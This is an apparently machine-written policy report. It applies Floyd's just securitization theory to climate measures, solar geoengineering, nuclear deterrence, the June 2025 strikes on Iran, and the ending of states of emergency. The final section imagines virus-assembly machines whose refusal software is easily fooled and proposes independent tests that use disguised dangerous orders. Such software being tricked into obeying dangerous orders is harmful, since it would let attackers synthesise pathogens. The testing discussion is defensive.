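At the present rate, the world emits about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide every five years, which adds roughly 0.1°C to peak warming. Cars, vans and aircraft emit around 5 billion tonnes a year. A worldwide ban on all driving and flying for five years would therefore avoid about 0.01°C of warming. It would also do enormous harm, so a short emergency of this kind fails macro-proportionality.

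The restrictions would have to last for decades to matter. Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century* reports that the path back to 1.5°C assumes emissions cuts of 6 per cent every year until 2035. The lockdowns of 2020, among the harshest peacetime restrictions in living memory, cut emissions by slightly less than that path requires in a single year. Lasting cuts have to come from replacing power stations, vehicles and boilers, and emergency powers are not particularly well suited to that.

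Nearly everyone contributes to climate change, so it is also hard to say whom the police should leave alone. Most drivers have by now moved from obliviousness to what Floyd calls harmful neglect, but each does very little of the damage, and many have no other way to get to work. Monitoring households would treat the whole population as suspects. It would also fail the least-harmful rule, because governments can control fuel before it reaches anyone's home. Half of the fossil carbon dioxide emitted in 2023 came from the products of 36 companies, according to the Carbon Majors database.

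Sanctions raise a different problem, because some of the largest emitters could block them. The G20 countries produce about three-quarters of global emissions. China, the United States and Russia are all among the six largest emitters, and each can veto Security Council sanctions. The United States has left the Paris Agreement, and its emissions rose more in 2025 than any other country's. Floyd recognizes that a powerful state might bully weaker ones into disobeying, as President Trump did in 2017 when he hinted that American aid could depend on a UN vote about Jerusalem. She says it would be important to prevent this but doesn't explain how to do it.

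She does name a binding regime that worked, the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It succeeded because the United States wanted it, after American manufacturers had phased out the chemicals and lobbied for international action. This weakens the case for an emergency version, because a binding treaty that the largest emitters wanted would be ordinary politics, and nobody could make them comply with one they opposed. The sanctions regime therefore seems unlikely to do better than milder options, and fails the chance-of-success condition.

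### Dimming the sun

Solar geoengineering could work much faster. Aircraft would spray reflective particles into the stratosphere to send some sunlight back into space, or ships would brighten clouds over the sea. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo had a similar effect and cooled the planet by about half a degree for a year or two.

Floyd (2023), in *Solar Geoengineering*, asks whether one state or a small group could justly deploy solar geoengineering. She would prefer a global agreement but thinks unilateral action is more likely. She starts from two proposals based on just war theory. Elizabeth Chalecki and Lisa Ferrari would let each state decide how many deaths or dollars of damage count as an existential threat, but then require the Security Council's approval. Kyle Fruh and Marcus Hedahl regard climate change as an unjust war and argue that a democratic state facing disappearance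 may defend itself without anyone's approval. A dissertation, *Geoengineering as Defensive War*, similarly argues that vulnerable states have a right to defend themselves.

Floyd objects that the first proposal turns back into global governance and lets a state set its threshold as low as it likes. She thinks the second sets the threshold too high, since climate change can destroy a people's way of life without making their country uninhabitable. Her example is the Saami of the Arctic, whose reindeer herding depends on snow.

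Floyd's own conclusion is more permissive than either. A democracy, a dictatorship or a private group could each be permitted to deploy solar geoengineering, because permission depends on whether the people under threat deserve protection. Once milder options have failed, a capable actor might have a duty to deploy it even against the wishes of the people it is rescuing. Floyd argues that consent protects the rescuer more than the victim, since people who agreed and ended up worse off would have little ground for complaint. But the Saami oppose geoengineering, and this argument gives them no way to refuse it. In her view, any good objection they had would already count under another condition, such as proportionality.

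Much therefore depends on proportionality, which Floyd applies more strictly than Fruh and Hedahl do. Fiji, Kiribati, the Marshall Islands and the Maldives have about 1.6 million people between them. Suppose geoengineering saved their islands but overcooled India, with 1.3 billion people. By simple addition, the harm would outweigh the benefit if each Indian suffered about one eight-hundredth as much as each islander would have without it. Floyd instead holds that a lesser harm to many people can outweigh a grave harm to a few only if the two are close enough in severity, and she admits that this case is hard.

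The islands are also a poor example because seas keep rising for centuries after temperatures stop rising, so dimming the sun would slow the flooding but might not save them. Extreme heat is the stronger just cause, because dimming the sun would ease it almost at once.

### One state or many?

Floyd's article covers only the decision to deploy. This report also applies her rules of conduct, which make unilateral deployment much harder to defend. Jim Haywood and colleagues (2013) modelled particles released only in the northern hemisphere and found that they caused drought in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. A northern country that wanted to cool itself cheaply might choose to spray this way. The least-harmful rule would require spraying to be balanced between the hemispheres and limited to the smallest amount that protects the people under threat.

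The greatest danger may be a sudden stop, because the particles fall out of the air within a year or two while the carbon dioxide stays. If a programme had been offsetting 1°C of warming and that warming returned in ten years, the planet would warm nearly four times as fast as it does now, and crops and wildlife would have little time to adapt. A single state's programme with a 2 per cent chance each year of ending abruptly because of a war, a coup or an election would have a 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64 per cent, chance of a sudden stop over 50 years. If several states kept spare aircraft and cut the yearly chance to 0.1 per cent, the chance over 50 years would be about 5 per cent.

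Broad agreement therefore makes the programme more likely to survive, gives the Sahel a say in where the aircraft fly, and makes a rival less likely to bomb the airfield. Deployment by one state today would fail the chance-of-success criterion, since nobody has shown that it would protect people better than cutting emissions and adapting. Deployment by broad agreement could pass one day, if research showed that the effects on rainfall were small and the partners had planned how to wind it down.

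Floyd concludes that if deployment might one day be a duty, research into it is a duty now, and that the US government should invest in that research. She worries that research will lead governments to put less effort into cutting emissions, and says that she too is uneasy about her findings. The worry is reasonable, but it is a weaker objection to research than to deploying a technology nobody has studied.

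### Nuclear protectors

Verified disarmament does not require emergency measures. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while each side's inspectors watched. South Africa dismantled six nuclear weapons and then let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its records and its uranium. Both efforts reduced the danger through ordinary politics. But governments have been letting such measures lapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

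The weapons themselves are harder to classify. A state that practises nuclear deterrence tries to protect its people by threatening to kill millions of others, which most reasonable people would find unacceptable in any other setting. Walzer defended deterrence as a response to a supreme emergency that had become permanent. Carrying out a threat against cities would violate the right to life and might also break Floyd's rule that a measure must harm the people it protects less than giving it up would. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that smoke from a war between the United States and Russia could ruin harvests and starve more than 5 billion people, including most of the population of both countries.

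A state that securitizes nuclear weapons is often also the source of the threat. Such a state can reduce the danger by changing its own behaviour, and it should consider doing so before it acts against other states. Pandemics differ because they have no government behind them, and a company that builds dangerous AI is, at least in theory, answerable to a state.

### The strikes on Iran

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces, commanders and scientists. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said the operation would remove a threat to "Israel's very survival". On 22 June American bombers hit the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and an American submarine fired cruise missiles at a site at Isfahan. A ceasefire followed two days later. Iran's government reported just over 1,000 deaths in Iran. Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel.

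Defenders of the attack had strong evidence about Iran's capability. The IAEA estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade. If enriched further, that was enough for about ten bombs, at roughly 42 kilograms each. On 12 June the agency's board had found Iran in breach of its obligations. Iran's leaders had called for Israel's disappearance for decades, and in 2024 they fired missiles at it twice. Defenders also argued that Iran's air defences were unusually weak and that Iran might soon move its nuclear work deeper underground.

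Critics answered that being able to build a nuclear weapon is not the same as intending to build one. In March 2025 the American director of national intelligence had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet on 15 June, two days after the attack began. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic argued that the attack was illegal, because self-defence doesn't justify using force to prevent an attack that the other side has not decided to make, with a weapon it does not have. Israel was also enforcing a rule against nuclear weapons that it doesn't accept for itself, since it is widely believed to have them and has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

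Macro-proportionality is the easiest condition for defenders of the strikes to meet. If a nuclear attack on Israel would kill 500,000 people and the strikes were expected to kill 1,100, the strikes only had to lower the probability of such an attack by about 0.2 percentage points. But they may not have lowered it at all, because a government that survives the strikes may decide that it needs a bomb.

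Past attacks on nuclear reactors have had mixed results. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that the attack pushed Iraq into a larger, secret weapons programme. Israel also destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria never rebuilt it.

Inspection worked for a time in Iran. Under a 2015 agreement Iran kept no more than 300 kilograms of uranium, enriched to 3.67 per cent, and the IAEA repeatedly confirmed that it was complying. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. After the 2025 strikes Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, whose inspectors could no longer say where the uranium enriched to 60 per cent was. That October the agency's head said that enrichment seemed to have stopped. But American estimates of how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme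 ranged from months to about two years, and in February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again.

Those later events can't settle whether the attack was justified under an evidence-relative standard, but the Iraqi precedent and the inspection record were already available in June 2025. On the public evidence, Iran could have become an existential threat to Israelis, but nobody had shown that it probably would, and bombing did not look more likely than a renewed agreement to prevent an Iranian weapon. The attack therefore seems to fail the criteria of just reason and chance of success. Secret intelligence that Iran had decided to build and use a bomb could change the verdict on just reason, though Israel would have to show it to someone independent.

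Some of the targets are hard to defend on any view of the threat. On 23 June Israel struck Tehran's Evin prison, which holds many political prisoners, and killed about 80 people by Iran's count. The prison had no part in enriching uranium, so the strike broke the rule that executors must aim only at the threat. It is also some evidence that Israel was trying to do more than stop a bomb.

| Measure | Verdict | What decides it |
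|---|---|---|
| Climate treaties, carbon tariffs, emergency declarations without new powers | No need to pass | These are ordinary politics |
| Worldwide emissions regime enforced by heavy sanctions | Cannot pass on present evidence | Chance of success, since the largest emitters could block it |
| Emergency ban on driving and flying for a few years | Cannot pass | Macro-proportionality |
| Police monitoring of household energy use | Cannot pass | Least harmful option, since governments can control fuel at its source |
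| Solar geoengineering by one state today | Cannot pass on present evidence | Chance of success, side effects abroad and the danger of a sudden stop |
| Solar geoengineering by broad agreement | Depends on a fact | Whether research shows small effects on rainfall and the partners can keep it going |
| Verified disarmament, treaty inspections | No need to pass | These are ordinary politics |
| Carrying out a nuclear threat against cities | Cannot pass | Right to life |
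| Preventive attack on a state without nuclear weapons | Depends on a fact | Whether it has probably decided to build and use a bomb, has refused inspection, and would be stopped, not just delayed |
| The June 2025 attack on Iran | Fails on the public evidence | Just reason, and chance of success compared with inspection |
| Preventive attack on a nuclear-armed state | Cannot pass on present evidence | Macro-proportionality, because of retaliation |

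## How does an emergency end when the danger does not?

An air strike may be over in a night, but sanctions, inspections and surveillance can outlast the ministers who ordered them. The last three of Floyd's eleven conditions deal with how emergency measures stop. Floyd's *Just Termination of Securitization* (2019) treats desecuritization as a series of actions with an end point, so that people can identify it and judge it. She sets three rules, on timing, action and long-term aim:

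1. A just emergency must end once the actor has neutralized the original threat and any related new objective existential threats. An unjust emergency must end immediately.
2. The actor should stop the emergency measures and the security language with immediate effect, and should ideally announce this in public.
3. The actor should take restorative measures suited to the situation, so that the emergency doesn't start again or provoke another in reaction.

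### Why ending is a duty

Starting an emergency is usually permitted but not required, at least until ordinary measures have failed. Floyd illustrates the difference by saying that Britain permits her to have six children but doesn't require her to have any. Once the threat is gone, ending the emergency is required, because no emergency can be justified without a just cause, and the just cause disappears with the threat. For example, a curfew imposed during an epidemic must end when the epidemic does, because it would then restrict people without protecting them.

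Floyd also judges the ending separately from the beginning. In 1942 the United States began forcing about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, into camps, without good evidence that they were dangerous. The last camp closed in 1946, but no president formally declared the internment order over until Gerald Ford did in 1976. In 1988 Congress apologized and granted each survivor $20,000. This was a better ending than most victims of emergencies get, but it didn't make the internment just. Conversely, a quarantine that was justified when it began doesn't become wrong in retrospect because a later government keeps it going a year too long.

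The minister who started an emergency may have left office by the time it should end. To decide who has the duty to end it, Floyd uses the philosopher David Miller's account of remedial responsibility, the responsibility for putting a bad situation right. Miller thinks people can have this responsibility because, for example, they caused the harm, benefited from it or are best able to repair it. A new government could therefore have a duty to end measures it never supported.

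### What cannot be neutralized

The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and countries stopped vaccinating the public against it. But scientists have since published the virus's genetic sequence, and the reconstruction of horsepox suggests that a skilled laboratory could rebuild smallpox too. Nobody can neutralize that knowledge, or the knowledge of how to build a nuclear bomb or a dangerous AI system. If the threat is that someone might use such knowledge, an emergency declared against it would never have to end.

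In September 2024 the US president extended the emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001 by another year "because the terrorist threat continues", according to the notice reproduced by Counsel Stack. There will probably always be some terrorist threat, so a president could give the same reason every year. Floyd's phrase "related new" threats could make such an emergency even harder to end, because a government could treat every new group as a continuation of the last one.

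### Defining the threat narrowly

One solution is to declare the emergency against a threat that can be removed, such as a particular group, laboratory or machine. If police find a group growing modified smallpox, they can seize the virus and arrest the members. The emergency should then be over, even though the instructions for making the virus still exist.

Floyd's text best supports this solution. Her condition of just reason requires a sufficiently high probability of harm, and dangerous knowledge alone rarely makes harm that likely. It seems reasonable to read "neutralized" as meaning that the probability has fallen back below the level that justified the emergency, not that harm has become impossible. A "related new" threat should have to meet the same standard on its own evidence.

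The probability of a catastrophe may be low only because of the emergency measures. Suppose a halt to some kind of research cuts the yearly risk from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent. During the halt, the threat looks neutralized. But if the government lifts the halt and the risk returns to 5 per cent, it may have a just cause to reimpose it. The decision to end the halt should depend on the risk that would remain if the best ordinary safeguards replaced it. If licences and inspections would keep the risk at 0.2 per cent, the halt should end, but if they would only reduce it to 4 per cent, there is still a case for continuing. The officials who hold the emergency powers shouldn't be the only people who estimate the remaining risk.

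A narrow definition doesn't help with Bostrom's imagined bomb made from glass, metal and a battery. Nearly everyone could make one, so arresting one group would barely reduce the danger.

### Turning the measure into ordinary law

Governments can also end a measure's emergency status by passing it as ordinary law, with public consent and regular review. They already handle much of the knowledge behind nuclear weapons this way. Students may learn how fission works, while states license and guard plutonium and enriched uranium, and international inspectors check the stocks. These controls have lasted for decades without a permanent emergency, largely because they apply to rare materials that few people need.

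The public can consent to permanent measures even when they are fairly burdensome. In the 2022 symposium by Floyd and colleagues, Roe cites Switzerland's plan to mobilize huge numbers of reservists as an example of managing a threat instead of eliminating it. The plan depends on compulsory military service, which 73 per cent of Swiss voters chose to keep in a 2013 referendum.

One risk is that emergency powers outlast the state of emergency, as they did in France. The state of emergency that Hollande declared in November 2015 was meant to last 12 days but continued for two years. *Permanent Emergency*, a law-journal post by Johnson, describes how parliament wrote several of the emergency powers into permanent law just before the state of emergency expired. Officials could still restrict people's movements without a warrant, close places of worship and set up security perimeters. In Johnson's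 view, the emergency had ended "in form rather than substance".

Floyd's rule on action requires the measures themselves to stop, so renaming them is not enough. But under her definition, a harsh law isn't securitization unless someone has declared a threat. Taken literally, this means her theory would not cover detention without trial if a parliament voted for it without declaring a threat. A better rule would allow a government to keep only what most reasonable people would have accepted before the emergency began, because people get used to emergency measures. De Londras argues that counterterrorism since 2001 has permanently lowered the standard of protection that rights provide.

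Her contribution to the symposium is the strongest evidence that such measures can become almost impossible to remove. She calls transnational counterterrorism a "juggernaut" from which there is no turning back. The mandates of the UN's counterterrorism bodies are time-limited but always renewed. The work has also drawn in agencies that were not concerned with security, such as UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency.

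Floyd replies that ending the emergency would be politically difficult but not impossible. Because the institutions involved depend on counterterrorism budgets, one option would be to redirect those institutions to another real threat, though she doubts that this would be morally justified. Her doubt seems right, since an agency given a new threat would have good reason to keep its old powers. She also asks whether milder measures need all three rules for ending, because they do less harm and so leave less to repair. Her text therefore supports using ordinary law for mild measures.

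### Could a permanent exception be just?

On Floyd's account, an emergency could in principle remain just for as long as the threat lasts, provided the danger stays high, nothing milder works, and it still meets her other conditions. She sets no maximum duration, and she accepted Wolfendale's example of a threat that has lasted for generations.

Those conditions can fail while the danger remains. Britain's lockdown, for example, would at some point have become disproportionate even if the virus was still spreading. The rule for unjust emergencies would then apply, so the government would have to end the lockdown immediately.

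A permanent emergency would also undermine the state it was supposed to protect. A democracy that governed by decree for fifty years would probably no longer protect people's autonomy, so it would stop being a just referent object. Its people would still deserve protection, but the government couldn't cite the survival of its political system as a reason to continue the emergency. A just permanent emergency is therefore very unlikely, though not impossible.

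### How emergencies have ended

About nine out of ten constitutions have emergency provisions, and governments use them often. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in the *Introduction* to their book on states of emergency, count at least 137 countries that declared one between 1985 and 2019. In early May 2020, 99 countries were in a constitutional state of emergency at once.

In *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) examined 850 emergencies and found that a fair share of countries quickly returned to their earlier level of civil liberties and institutional quality. Others took a very long time, and some may never have returned in practice. Countries returned more slowly where the constitution gave the executive more additional power during an emergency. Leaders may be slower to give up greater powers, although countries with such constitutions may also differ in other ways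 that slow the return.

Some governments break the rules on emergencies. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali 2022) classed 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful, a category that includes emergencies that ran past their maximum term. Unlawful emergencies were more likely in autocracies. But *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2026) found that during the pandemic they were substantially more likely in democracies. So a time limit in a democratic constitution does not guarantee that the government will obey it.

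The emergency Turkey declared after the failed coup of July 2016 was meant to last three months but lasted two years, according to *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney 2020). In that time the government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees and changed the constitution to strengthen the president. The paper finds that, across 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016, democracy was 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Part of this link may exist because leaders who want more power have a motive to declare emergencies. Even so, waiting for the powers to fade is a poor plan. *Stopping state repression* (Davenport and Appel 2022) describes repression as "sticky", meaning that it is unlikely to stop unless something disturbs it.

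The United States has tried yearly renewal. As Little recounts, a Senate committee formed in 1973 found four outdated emergencies still in effect, including the banking emergency Franklin Roosevelt declared in 1933. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended them. Under the act, an emergency lapses after one year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, and Congress can end it sooner (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, *One Year of Trumps Energy Emergency in Context and in Court*, 2026).

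Renewal soon became routine. Fortune (2019) reported that 31 of the 58 emergencies declared since 1979 were still in effect. The oldest dates from the Iran hostage crisis. The hostages came home in January 1981, but the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* records that the president renewed the emergency again in November 2025. Most of these declarations support economic sanctions, so few Americans notice them. They are better evidence of the weakness of yearly renewal than of life under emergency rule.

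Israel has been in a state of emergency since 1948. Johnson notes that the Knesset keeps extending it partly because some of the country's rules are valid only during an emergency, and those rules would need replacing before the state of emergency could end.

Covid-19 powers ended in different ways. Britain's Coronavirus Act had a two-year limit and required a House of Commons vote every six months, and most of its remaining temporary powers lapsed in March 2022. But England's lockdowns rested mainly on a 1984 public health law that is still in force. In the United States, Congress voted to end the national Covid-19 emergency, and President Biden signed the resolution in April 2023, a month before he had planned to end it himself. One danger is that governments can prolong emergency powers by moving them from one real threat to another. Hungary's pandemic emergency was due to end in spring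 2022, but the government then declared a new one because of the war in Ukraine, after parliament had amended the constitution to allow it.

### An exit clause for a two-year halt

Suppose a new desktop machine can assemble a complete virus from a computer file. Police learn that a terrorist group has bought five of them, and tests show that the machine's software, which should refuse dangerous orders, is easy to fool. The government bans all use of the machines for two years and seizes them from hospitals, universities and companies. If the ban meets Floyd's starting conditions, her three rules determine when it must end, but the law itself would need a more precise clause, such as the one below.

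The ban ends early if police have recovered the group's five machines and new software refuses dangerous orders in independent tests. The law should state how many tests the software must pass. Software that obeys one dangerous order in a hundred would still pass 100 tests without an error about 37 per cent of the time. It would pass 300 only about 5 per cent of the time, so 300 is a much safer number. The testers should also disguise the orders, as a terrorist would.

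The ban expires after two years unless parliament votes to renew it, and the vote takes place a few months earlier so that the outcome doesn't depend on how busy parliament is. Floyd's rule on timing is based on the threat rather than a date, so parliament should be able to renew the ban if the group is still at large. But the government should first have to prove all five starting conditions again with fresh evidence. To stop renewal becoming a habit, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed requiring a larger majority each time, rising to 80 per cent. Similarly, South Africa's constitution lets parliament first extend a state of emergency by a simple majority, but requires 60 per cent for later extensions.

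Strict rules on states of emergency can lead governments to use other legal powers instead, though. South Africa responded to Covid-19 by declaring a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, and a minister kept renewing it for two years without those votes. Bjørnskov and Voigt likewise find that governments use executive decrees as a substitute for states of emergency. The expiry date should therefore apply to the ban on the machines, whatever legal power the government uses to impose it.

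An outside court, with its own technical advisers and access to secret evidence, decides whether the trigger has been met. It can end the ban early but can't extend it. Floyd raises the possibility of courts that enforce principles like hers, but the quality of the review matters as much as its existence. France's highest administrative court said it would examine emergency measures with the strictest scrutiny, but an analysis that Johnson cites found that it applied a lower standard to nearly half of them. The clause should say that the government has to prove its case, and that it loses if it responds late or not at all.

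To repair the harm its measures caused, the government returns the machines, compensates laboratories for lost work, and helps patients whose treatment the ban delayed. It deletes any data it collected on users who had no connection with the group. On Miller's account, the manufacturer should pay part of the cost if it knowingly sold machines with weak safeguards. The government also publishes what it found, including any mistakes it made. If it wrongly accused a university's researchers of helping the group, clearing their names may restore more trust than the money.

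The manufacturer might simply wait two years for the ban to lapse. The government can prevent this by funding work on the software from the start and by drafting a licensing law before the ban expires. If the software still fails its tests but police have caught the group, the emergency should end and the licensing law should take over. The government could then refuse licences for unsafe machines, as it does for unsafe aircraft. A halt to AI training would need the same four parts, but its trigger would be much harder to write, because there is no agreed test for whether a future system can be controlled.
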